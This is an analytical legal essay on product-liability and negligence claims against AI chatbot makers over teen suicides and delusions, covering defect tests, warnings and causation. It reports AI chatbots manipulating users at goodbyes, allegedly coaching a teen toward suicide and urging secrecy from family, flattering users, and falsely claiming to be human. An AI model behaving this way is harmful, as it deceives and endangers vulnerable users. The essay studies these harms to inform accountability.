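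Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Compensation covers medically recognized damage to psychological health, so a user with a delusional disorder would not need to show a physical injury. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume one, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

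The European rules keep the distinction in *Winter* between information and products. The preamble says that information is not a product, and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. A company sued in Paris could therefore still argue that a chatbot's reply is information and that only the software behind it is a product.

### Two tests for a defective design

California juries can find a design defective under either of two tests, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the **consumer expectations test** in the state's jury instructions, jurors measure the product against the safety that ordinary users expect. Under the **risk-benefit test**, which lawyers elsewhere call risk-utility, they weigh the danger of the design against its benefits. Groban summarizes this as comparing the gravity and likelihood of the danger with the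 feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design.

*Barker* also shifted the burden of proof. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the manufacturer knows far more about its engineering choices than the victim does. This gap in knowledge is even wider for language models, whose training data and internal tests are usually secret.

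*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited the consumer expectations test. In a collision, the left front wheel of a woman's car had collapsed into the floor and broken her ankles. The California Supreme Court held that the test applies only when jurors can judge from users' everyday experience how safe a design should be. Ordinary people know that a car shouldn't explode while waiting at a light, but not how a wheel should behave in a particular crash, so the jury needed expert evidence and the risk-benefit test.

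Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is harder for plaintiffs to satisfy than the consumer expectations test. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and its omission makes the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff normally has to prove this. Texas, where families brought one of the Character.AI suits, also requires a safer alternative by statute. Florida's Supreme Court declined to impose such a requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), so Megan Garcia could have relied on consumer expectations instead.

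| Rule | What the jury considers | Who must prove it | Must there be a safer alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, consumer expectations | Whether the product was as safe as ordinary users expect | Plaintiff | No |
| California, risk-benefit | Whether benefits outweigh risks | Company, once the plaintiff shows causation | Not strictly, but it is a main factor |
| Restatement (Third), section 2 | Whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk | Plaintiff | Normally yes |
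| Florida | Mainly consumer expectations | Plaintiff | No, but it can be evidence |

According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines plead the consumer expectations test. OpenAI will probably cite *Soule* and argue that nobody has an everyday sense of how a language model should behave after months of conversation. If the Raines keep the complaint simple, they can reasonably answer that jurors don't need to understand machine learning to know that a homework assistant should not coach a boy toward suicide. A complaint that OpenAI chose the wrong training signal is more like the claim about the wheel in *Soule*, which the court found too technical for this test.

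### A chatbot that resists goodbyes

The tests are easier to understand when applied to one narrow feature. Suppose Owen, the invented sixteen-year-old, tells Tern at midnight that he is going to bed. Tern answers, "Already? I was about to tell you something," and he stays for another half hour.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Harvard Business School professor Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, examines how companion chatbots reply when users say goodbye. The researchers had a language model pose as a user of six popular companion apps, chat for a while and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. They counted the replies in which the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, others hinted at a secret or said they needed the user, and a few role-played grabbing the user by the wrist.

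PolyBuzz resisted 59% of the goodbyes, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. If Tern behaved like Character.AI and Owen said goodnight on 90 evenings, it would have tried about 24 times to keep him from leaving.

The researchers also found, in experiments with 3,300 American adults, that manipulative farewells increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral one. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the effect. The same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling.

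Under the consumer expectations test, this feature avoids Judge Kuhl's problem of users who want different things. A grandmother and a student may use a chatbot for different purposes, but both expect to be able to leave without being pressured to stay. Jurors have also said goodbye to people themselves, so they could probably apply the test without an expert. However, the test concerns safety, and most adults who get a clingy message are only annoyed. Tern's makers would argue that being irritating doesn't make a product dangerous. Owen's mother would reply that the relevant user is a teenager who is losing sleep and writing about despair.

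The plaintiff has better evidence on most parts of the risk-benefit test. The alternative design is a chatbot that lets users leave when they say goodnight, and Flourish shows that companies can build one. Tern's makers might object that Flourish is a wellness app and so a different kind of product, but Chai, a companion app, tried less than a quarter as often as PolyBuzz to keep users from leaving. Changing the behavior should be cheap, since it involves only one kind of reply.

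Clinging mainly benefits the company, by making sessions longer. According to the Restatement, harm to corporate earnings does not count when weighing a design's risks and benefits. Some adults enjoy jealous or dramatic characters, and a company could let them opt in, but the feature would be hard to defend as a default for a sixteen-year-old.

The risk is the weak part of her case. De Freitas and colleagues measured extra messages and feelings of manipulation, not injuries, and their participants were adults in short experimental chats. The study doesn't show whether a clingy farewell ever contributed to a suicide attempt. In California, she would have to show that the feature contributed to Owen's injury before Tern's makers had to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. A claim based on farewells alone would probably fail. The feature is more useful as part of a larger claim, for example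 that Tern pressed users to keep chatting at night and also stopped showing its crisis message in long chats.

### A safer design when every reply varies

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same message can produce a safe reply one time and a dangerous one the next. No alternative model will be safe every time. A plaintiff therefore has to compare how often the chatbot and the proposed alternative give harmful replies in the same conversations.

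A difference between two versions of a chatbot is easy to detect when the fault is common. Suppose one version resists 53 of 200 goodbyes and another resists 27 of 200, the rates for Character.AI and Chai. If both versions were equally likely to resist, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 500 comparisons. Rare faults need far more data. If one version gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 crisis conversations and another in one of every 2,000, an expert would need about 47,000 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company can run tests on that scale, but a grieving family probably can't unless the court gives the family's experts access to the model.

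The alternative design could be a new model, a filter, a change to the model's written instructions, or a rule that sends certain conversations to a more cautious model. The smaller the change, the harder it is for the company to argue that it would have spoiled the product. Plaintiffs also need to test the version the user had, with its settings and stored memories. Companies often update or retire models, so plaintiffs' lawyers should ask the court early to order the company to preserve that version.

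An alternative design that is safer on average can still create new dangers. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide would score well on tests for harmful instructions but might fail a user who needs to talk. Jurors count such drawbacks under the risk-benefit test, so the expert should measure them. The alternative must also remain roughly the same kind of product. Courts are generally reluctant to condemn a whole category of products, such as alcohol or backyard pools, and would be just as reluctant to accept that companion chatbots should not be sold at all.

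Some plaintiffs may call a dangerous reply a manufacturing defect so that no jury has to weigh risks and benefits. But variation is part of how a language model works, so a judge is more likely to treat the failure as a matter of design. The manufacturing-defect argument is strongest when something plainly broke, such as a filter switched off by mistake.

### Negligence without a defect

A family that cannot prove a defect might still argue that the company acted unreasonably. In *Gilead*, the California Supreme Court was skeptical of this argument. Justice Groban feared that plaintiffs could bypass the established defect tests and leave the jury with only a general sense of what was reasonable. He gave the example of a carmaker whose cars are safe by every test but lack automatic emergency braking. Under a broader duty, customers could sue it for not offering the technology sooner.

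The holding covers only drug manufacturers that are slow to sell a safer drug, and the majority left the question open for other industries. Chief Justice Guerrero agreed with the result but would have held that negligence claims against manufacturers always require a defect. She said the majority had created unnecessary uncertainty in other industries. The case produced four opinions, one of them a dissent (At the Lectern, *Supreme Court finds no liability for delay in marketing alternative*, 2026).

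*Gilead* most threatens claims that a chatbot company had a safer model in its laboratory and released it too late. A family should not concede, as the *Gilead* plaintiffs did, that the product in use was acceptable. Groban noted that patients can still prove an existing drug was negligently designed by pointing to a better alternative, so evidence about the safer model could be admitted as proof of a defect.

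The court's reasons also apply poorly to software. A drug company cannot know early on whether a new drug is safer, and it needs years of trials and a regulator's approval before selling it. A chatbot company can change its product much faster. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days.

Companies that keep running their products may also owe care in how they run them. In *Hacala v. Bird Rides* (2023), a woman tripped at dusk over a rental scooter parked where the company's city permit did not allow it. The company could locate its scooters through its app but had not removed the badly parked ones. The California appeal court held that it owed her a duty, and Judge Kuhl relied on *Hacala* in the social media cases. The Raines' allegation that OpenAI flagged 377 of Adam's messages and kept the conversation going is similar, because it concerns what the company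 did with information it had. OpenAI would answer that Bird rented out its scooters, whereas *Gilead* concerns manufacturers.

That answer would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's main argument that ChatGPT is a service. If Judge Schulman agrees that it is, OpenAI can hardly claim the protection that *Gilead* gives to makers of non-defective products. Each label also has disadvantages for the families, as in Owen's case. Both sides may argue in the alternative, so each will probably ask the judge to accept its preferred label and prepare for the other one.

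## What must the maker warn about, and whom?

A company may have to warn people about a danger it leaves in its chatbot. A failure-to-warn claim doesn't require the jury to decide how the language model should have worked, but the plaintiff has to show that a warning would have changed what someone did.

### Known and knowable risks

California's main authority is its Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). Carl Anderson, a shipyard electrician, blamed his lung disease on asbestos that other men had installed and removed around him since 1941. The court held that the manufacturers could try to show the jury that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. A maker must warn of risks that, when it distributes the product, are known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available. The court thought that a duty to warn of unknowable risks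 would turn manufacturers into insurers.

In negligence, the plaintiff must also show that a reasonably careful company would have given the warning, which strict liability does not require. Suppose scientists generally accepted that nightly use of companion chatbots makes some lonely teenagers dependent, but the makers of Tern, the invented assistant that Owen used, had found no such effect in their own study. A jury might find that they were not negligent in trusting their study. Under strict liability they could still be liable, because users should have had the chance to decide for themselves. Justice Mosk, writing separately in *Anderson*, thought this was often "a distinction without a substantial difference", since both claims depend on what the company knew or should have known.

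The negligence version matters for chatbots because it does not require a product. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, which went to trial without the strict product claims, ten of the twelve jurors answered yes to every question about negligence and failure to warn, according to Good Morning America (2026). The jury awarded $6 million, half of it punitive (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). The verdict does not bind other courts, but it suggests a family could win on a missing warning even if Judge Schulman decides ChatGPT is a service.

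It is debatable whether science has established that chatbots cause dependence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence that some users have become, or may become, emotionally dependent on chatbots, and that signs of dependence are associated with heavy use. It also describes the evidence on mental health as limited, with small samples and no long-term studies. OpenAI could use that caveat against a claim over a death in 2025. The caveat would not help Tern's makers defend their crisis message, because their own testers had told them the message failed in long chats.

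### Dangers that are already obvious

A maker need not warn about a danger that ordinary users recognize, such as the sharpness of a kitchen knife. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court extended this idea to trained users. An air-conditioning technician had inhaled a poisonous gas that forms when refrigerant is heated. The court held that the manufacturer had no duty to warn professionals who should already have known of the hazard.

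In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents allege that ordinary people would not expect a homework tool with built-in safeguards to make a teenager dependent on it or discuss suicide methods with him. They add that the occasional crisis hotline message made ChatGPT look safer than it was. Chatbot companies can say that everybody knows ChatGPT is software, but these alleged dangers are less obvious.

As news coverage of deaths like Adam's grows, this argument will weaken, because a company can more easily say that parents knew the risk. The same coverage also makes it harder for the company to deny that it knew.

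The plaintiffs say the companies failed to disclose four main risks: sexual content, chatbots falsely claiming to be human or a therapist, dependence, and safeguards that weaken in long chats.

On dependence, Megan Garcia's complaint quotes a journal entry in which Sewell wrote that he could not go a day without the Character he felt he had fallen in love with. The Raines cite Sam Altman's remark that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". The remark is weak evidence because Altman made it in July 2025, three months after Adam died, and was talking about whether such chats should be legally confidential.

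The Raines cite OpenAI's August 2025 figures on long chats. GPT-4o scored 100% on single-prompt tests about self-harm instructions, but 73.5% on tests that ran over several turns. OpenAI published the lower score after Adam's death, so the Raines will have to argue that the company could have run the longer tests earlier.

### Telling the child or telling the parent

The Raines say that OpenAI had to warn both its users and their families. For an adult such as Zane Shamblin, the company would normally have to warn only the user. The argument for also warning the family is stronger when the user is sixteen, because dependence on the chatbot distorts the judgment he would need to heed a warning about it.

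Drug law offers a partial model for warning parents. In *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue a drug company for failing to warn, but the warning has to go to the doctor, who decides whether to prescribe the drug. A chatbot company can't rely on parents in the same way, since a teenager can usually open an account without them. To reach them, it would have to ask for a parent's address when a minor signs up, or require a linked account. Some teenagers would have good reason to object, for example a gay boy whose parents don't know he is gay. A general notice to parents about the product's risks avoids most of this problem because it reveals nothing about what the child writes.

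The North Carolina couple suing Google add a third possible recipient of a warning, the school that handed out the Chromebook. Under *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a California supplier can satisfy its duty to warn by relying on an intermediary to pass on the warning, but only if it actually and reasonably relies on the intermediary and the intermediary knows about the danger. If a court applied that rule, Google would have to show what it told the school.

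An age rating is often the only safety information a parent sees. Character.AI was rated 12+ until August 2024. On Apple's store, the rating depends on the developer's answers to questions about the app's content, so a false answer would be the company's own misstatement. The rating can matter even if no parent reads it, because parents can set a phone to block apps rated above a certain age, and an app with too low a rating would not be blocked.

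California holds sellers to what they tell the public about safety. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), a mother gave her thirteen-year-old son a golf-practice device whose packaging called it "completely safe". The ball hit him in the head and caused brain damage. The state Supreme Court held the sellers liable for the false statement without requiring proof of carelessness. An age rating of 12+ is vaguer than "completely safe", and a company could argue that it is a rough guide to violence and bad language and was never meant to cover dependence. The rating would help a parent more in a case against a company whose app had sexual conversations with children, because people expect a rating to cover sexual content.

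### Would a warning have changed anything?

In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the failure-to-warn claim gave no reason to believe Garcia would have read a warning about their product. She had not alleged that she monitored Sewell's devices, used parental restrictions or routinely read software warnings.

Judge Conway, of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, accepted that causation can defeat a failure-to-warn claim in two ways. A plaintiff who did not read a product's warning cannot blame its wording for the injury, a rule she took from a case about a candle, and a plaintiff who already knew the risk cannot blame the lack of a warning. But she knew of no authority that requires a plaintiff to plead a history of obeying warnings. Garcia had alleged that with a warning she would have kept Sewell off the app and looked for other help, which was enough at the pleading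 stage.

At trial, Garcia would have needed evidence that a warning would have made a difference. Sewell's parents had taken him to a therapist and confiscated his phone, which suggests that they would have acted on a warning. The defense could have replied that he soon found the phone. Even so, a therapist who knew about the app might have treated him differently.

Some states help plaintiffs with a heeding presumption, under which jurors assume the user would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the company shows otherwise. The presumption comes from a comment in an older edition of the *Restatement* that lets sellers assume people will follow the warnings they provide. Texas courts reasoned in 1972 that plaintiffs should get the same assumption when there was no warning.

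Families suing in California probably can't rely on a presumption that an adequate warning would have been heeded. In *Motus v. Pfizer*, a widow blamed her husband's suicide on an antidepressant, and a federal judge predicted in 2001 that California would not adopt the presumption. She lost because the doctor who prescribed the drug had not read the warnings Pfizer provided.

A grieving parent will nearly always testify, sincerely, that a warning would have led them to act differently. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy, the California Supreme Court dealt with this hindsight by asking what a prudent person in the patient's position would have done. If a court applied the same approach to Owen's mother, the jury would consider whether a prudent parent would have taken Tern off his phone after learning that its crisis message often failed in long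 chats, and most jurors would probably say yes.

### Fine print and contradictory messages

A warning must be adequate in content and likely to reach the reader. OpenAI's terms of use require minors to have a parent's consent, but that rule is a poor warning, whatever its force as a contract. Users may miss it. When Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to sign up for an invented social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, 98% missed the clause. The consent rule also doesn't tell parents what the danger is.

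A prominent notice can fail if it is too general. In *Anderson*, the court worried that companies could escape liability with warnings so broad that they were "practically useless". ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes warns a student to check his chemistry answers but does not inform his mother about months of intimate conversation with the chatbot.

Unlike asbestos, chatbots can also contradict their own warning labels. Character.AI has shown users a notice that everything Characters say is made up, but Garcia alleges that many Characters insisted they were real people. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a chatbot answered a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?" A notice in small gray text is unlikely to outweigh messages like that.

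In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could find that a drug company had promoted a dangerous antibiotic so vigorously that its printed warnings lost their effect. Plaintiffs could argue that a chatbot's replies undermine its maker's warnings in the same way.

Judge Conway's ruling on Garcia's unfair-trade claim supports the same conclusion. She found it enough that Garcia alleged Sewell believed the Characters were real. But she noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist Characters were licensed, so that part of the deception claim had less support.

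### Do reminders that the chatbot is not human help?

Several states now require such reminders, but the experiments so far offer little reason to expect much from them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when it had no label and by 13.1 points when it had a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim of persuading them.

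Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested a situation closer to the lawsuits. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Stronger banners, which warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, made people trust it slightly less but did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. People also felt just as understood and cared for.

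The two studies seem to conflict on whether explicit warnings work. One likely reason is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed a specific hidden purpose, while a banner about agreeable chatbots lets each reader assume that only other people are being flattered. People may also find it easier to discount an argument about policy than praise of their own behavior. Both studies tested adults in short conversations, so neither shows how a warning affects a teenager after six months.

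Knowing that a companion is artificial does not prevent attachment. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes research in which people considered their relationships with chatbots genuine while accepting that the chatbots themselves were not. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who wrote "I know this is an AI, a program" and still worried about what would happen to the chatbot if the user could no longer talk to it. Some people even find it easier to confide because of this knowledge. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), some participants felt more at ease because the chatbot was not human, though one felt less close to it because its empathy was not real.

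The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo go further and argue that reminders could do harm. They think a reminder may make an isolated person feel even more alone and, in the worst case, strengthen a wish to die and join the chatbot, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Their paper is an opinion piece and no experiment has tested the worst case, but Sewell's last messages about coming home make it hard to dismiss. A company could reasonably pause its reminders when a user is in distress and offer crisis help instead.

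In the lawsuits, this research weakens the argument that warning the user would have prevented the harm. It offers little evidence about warnings to parents, who are not under the chatbot's influence and can take the phone away. Families of minors therefore have a better warning claim than families of adults.

### Warning after release

The *Anderson* test depends on what was knowable when the company distributed the product. A company that learns of a danger later may still be negligent if it gives no warning. In *Lunghi v. Clark Equipment* (1984), a case about a front-end loader, a California appeal court held that a manufacturer's knowledge of a hazard could require it to act after the sale.

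The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* requires a warning after sale when a reasonable seller would give one. The risk must be substantial and serious enough to justify the cost of warning. The users must be identifiable and probably unaware of the risk, and the seller must be able to reach them with a warning they can act on. Finding the current user of an old loader that has changed hands four times can be difficult, but a chatbot company can show every user a message within hours.

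OpenAI had described the sycophancy problem on its website before Stein-Erik Soelberg died, but in *Lyons* his estate could argue that the duty to warn required a warning inside ChatGPT, where heavy users would see it. Causation would be difficult to prove, though, because a man who believes that people around him are plotting to kill him may well ignore the warning or treat it as part of the plot.

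For software, the date of distribution is uncertain. A user who opened an account in 2023 may be talking to a model the company released last week. Plaintiffs can argue that each new model is a new distribution, so the company must warn of every risk knowable by then.

### When a warning is not enough

A company can't always choose to warn about a danger instead of removing it. Under the *Restatement*, it should adopt a safer design if that design is reasonable and a warning would leave a significant risk. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic ignored a prominent warning against mounting a tire on a rim of the wrong size, and the tire exploded. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld the verdict for him because a safer tire design was available.

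Tern's makers could have told parents that the crisis message might not appear in long chats. Owen's mother might then have removed the app, but a boy whose mother missed the notice would have been in the same danger as before. Once the testers reported the fault, the makers should have warned parents while they repaired it. A notice would not have excused them from making the repair.

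## How can a chatbot be shown to have caused the harm?

Even if Owen's mother proves that Tern was defective and its makers were careless, she could still lose if she can't show that Tern caused his injury. Owen was depressed before he used Tern, so the company will say he would have injured himself anyway. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims in the chatbot suits will probably depend on causation. A January 2026 article on Mondaq noted that the court in *Raine* had not resolved the issue, and no court appears to have done so since.

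Lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether a product of this kind can cause this kind of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it caused this person's harm. The distinction comes mainly from suits over drugs and chemicals. Many families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and most lost because studies had not shown that the drug causes such defects, although nobody doubted that the mothers had taken it. In chatbot cases the scientific evidence is thin, but plaintiffs often have a written record of what the product told the person who was harmed.

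### Would it have happened anyway?

The basic test is "but for" causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrong. The wrong is usually carelessness in making the chatbot rather than the decision to offer one, so jurors have to compare what happened to Owen with what would have happened if Tern's makers had been careful. If his mother complains about the missing crisis message, she has to show that seeing it would probably have changed what he did. If she complains that Tern's replies deepened his despair, jurors have to compare Tern with a chatbot that answered more sensibly. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* pleads defective design and failure to warn separately, so they will need a causation argument for each.

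The Raines allege that OpenAI could have stopped Adam's dangerous conversations or sent them to a human reviewer. They add that it already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. This helps to show that intervention was possible. The Raines still have to persuade jurors that intervention would probably have saved him, and that he would not have gone to another website instead.

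"Probably" means more than 50%. Suppose research showed that a crisis message prevents one in three injuries like Owen's. With no other evidence, his mother would lose, because the message would more likely have failed than worked. Courts in California and Florida have refused to award damages merely for the loss of a chance. She therefore needs evidence about Owen himself. For example, if a friend had sent him a hotline number in December and he had called it, jurors could infer that he would have called again in February.

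California's "substantial factor" test normally includes the but-for test, with an exception for causes that would each have been enough alone. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house, and neither fire-setter can escape liability by blaming the other. A family could argue that the exception applies to depression and a chatbot, but they would then have to prove that the chatbot alone would have been enough to cause the harm. That is usually harder than proving that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot.

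A plaintiff does not have to prove that the chatbot caused the whole illness. A man with bipolar disorder who sued in July 2026 alleges that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had, according to Law360. In California, a defendant that makes an existing condition worse is liable for the worsening. His experts would have to estimate how bad the episode would have been without ChatGPT.

### Suicide as an intervening act

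A plaintiff who proves but-for causation must still prove proximate cause, and for a long time this requirement defeated most suits over suicides. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself eight months later. The U.S. Supreme Court held that his own act, not the collision, was the proximate cause of his death.

Courts made exceptions for hospitals and jails that had custody of the person, and for defendants whose wrong had destroyed the person's ability to reason. California's leading case is the appeal decision *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). If the defendant negligently caused a mental condition in which the person could not understand the act or control the impulse, the suicide does not break the chain of causation, but it does if the person could control the impulse. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress,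 plaintiffs need to show only that the wrong was a substantial factor in the suicide.

The negligence rule in *Tate* fits the delusion cases best. If ChatGPT caused Joseph Ceccanti's delusions, as his family alleges, he may not have understood what he was doing. The rule fits *Raine* less well, because OpenAI can point out that Adam wrote about suicide for months. His parents could call a psychiatrist to explain that a person may plan a suicide and still be unable to resist the impulse.

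The modern law of intervening acts gives families a better argument. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a man could not get out of a telephone booth before a car hit it. The California Supreme Court let him sue the companies responsible for the booth, even though the driver was allegedly drunk, because a jury could find such a crash foreseeable. The *Restatement* goes further by not excusing the defendant when the likelihood of the intervening act is what makes the defendant's conduct careless. Tern's crisis message exists because some users may hurt themselves, so its makers can hardly call Owen's injury an outside event.

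Other states have also relaxed the old rule. In *Kivland v. Columbia Orthopaedic Group* (2011), a man killed himself after spinal surgery left him in severe pain. The Missouri Supreme Court allowed his family's wrongful death claim to proceed if expert evidence could show that the surgeon's negligence caused the suicide. Judge Schulman might reach the same result in California by reading *Tate* narrowly, since that case predates most of the state's modern law on foreseeability.

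### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

According to Futurism, OpenAI denied in its answer that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argued in the alternative that, if anything could be called a cause, the harm was "caused or contributed to, directly and proximately, in whole or in part" by his misuse of the product.

OpenAI relies on four main facts:

- **Earlier suicidal thoughts.** Adam told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.
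- **Referrals.** Besides referring Adam to help more than 100 times, ChatGPT refused many of his requests (Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*).
- **Broken rules.** In addition to its rule on parental consent, OpenAI cites a policy that bars anyone from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It also says he disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.
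- **Other people.** OpenAI blames Adam's "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care" and the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". The wording appears in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

OpenAI also said the Raines had quoted Adam's chats selectively. According to PC Gamer, the company filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's account of the chats.

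The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Insurance Journal, 2025). He also said the company had not explained the last hours of Adam's life, when ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him and offered to write a suicide note. The Raines argue that ChatGPT caused the harm by forming a bond with Adam and pulling him away from the people in his life who supported him (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

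Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are OpenAI's strongest point. But many people live with such thoughts for years, and his parents can ask why he died seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly. The referrals might show that crisis messages could not have helped him, which would defeat a claim that ChatGPT should have shown more of them, or that a referral does little good if the chatbot then carries on helping. If the complaint is right that ChatGPT itself told Adam how to phrase requests so that it would answer, the argument that he disguised his intentions is weak.

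Blaming others for not responding may also hurt OpenAI's defense. The Raines allege that ChatGPT urged Adam to hide his plans from his family. If the transcripts confirm this, OpenAI will be blaming people for missing signs that its own product helped conceal.

### Dividing the fault

If jurors find that both OpenAI and Adam were at fault, California reduces the damages by Adam's share of the fault. Under *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), even a plaintiff who is 90% at fault recovers 10%. California extended this rule to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). In Florida, since March 2023, a plaintiff who is more than 50% at fault for his own injury generally recovers nothing.

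Suppose a jury values Owen's injury at $1,000,000, with $200,000 for medical costs and $800,000 for suffering. It finds Tern's makers 60% at fault, Owen 25% and his father 15%. In California, the company would owe 60% of the award for suffering ($480,000), because each defendant pays only its own share of those damages. It could also have to pay $150,000 of the medical costs, which is everything except Owen's 25% share, for a total of $630,000. If the case were in Florida and the jury had put Owen's share at 51%, he would get nothing.

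California judges a child's conduct against that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience. A sixteen-year-old can therefore be at fault, but jurors may expect little caution from a boy whose chatbot used a pet name for him and told him it understood. Courts disagree about adults with mental illness. Many judge a mentally ill person who is injured by what he was capable of, but hold one who injures someone else to the ordinary standard. A man who trusted ChatGPT because he was psychotic would do better in a court that considers his capacity.

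In some cases, perhaps the jury should not compare the victim's fault with the defendant's. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a suicidal patient jumped from a hospital window, and the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to reduce her damages because the hospital had a duty to protect her from harming herself. A family could make the same argument about a chatbot's safeguards against self-harm. The argument would be strongest where the company had detected a crisis, because a chatbot company does not take charge of every user as a hospital does of a patient.

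Product makers can also plead misuse. In California, misuse is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Because many teenagers confide in chatbots, this use is foreseeable, and a teenager's breach of the terms of use would at most reduce the damages.

### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule is in section 1714.46 of the Civil Code.

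Without AB 316, a company might have argued that a chatbot's reply was an intervening act, much as a railroad once blamed a passenger's own decision. Tern's makers can no longer tell jurors that Tern decided by itself to discourage Owen from talking to his mother. They can still argue that he would have injured himself anyway, that nobody could have foreseen such a reply, or that someone else was at fault, because the statute expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

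A company's lawyer could therefore use much of the same evidence about an unpredictable model to argue that the harm was not foreseeable. But jurors may then wonder why a careful company would offer teenagers a companion whose behavior it could not predict. It is also unclear whether AB 316 covers deaths before 2026, such as Adam's. California courts presume that new statutes do not apply to past events unless the legislature clearly says so, though a judge might treat AB 316 as a rule about what lawyers may argue at trial, which could let it apply to cases over earlier deaths.

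### What the studies have found

There is strong evidence of general causation for antidepressants, meaning that they can cause suicidal thoughts or behavior in young people, but nobody has comparable data on chatbots. In 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration pooled 24 trials that had randomly assigned about 4,400 children and teenagers to a drug or a placebo. About 4% of those on the drugs developed suicidal thoughts or behavior, against 2% of those on the placebo.

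In a four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published in March 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less contact with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Every participant used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show what four weeks without it would have done. The randomized comparisons gave small and mixed results. For example, personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent.

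A company can cite a 2025 trial in which a chatbot helped. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and put 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among the depressed Therabot users, much more than in the waiting group. The result is evidence against the claim that confiding in software is harmful in itself. It is weak evidence about Character.AI, because clinicians designed Therabot and staff monitored its messages.

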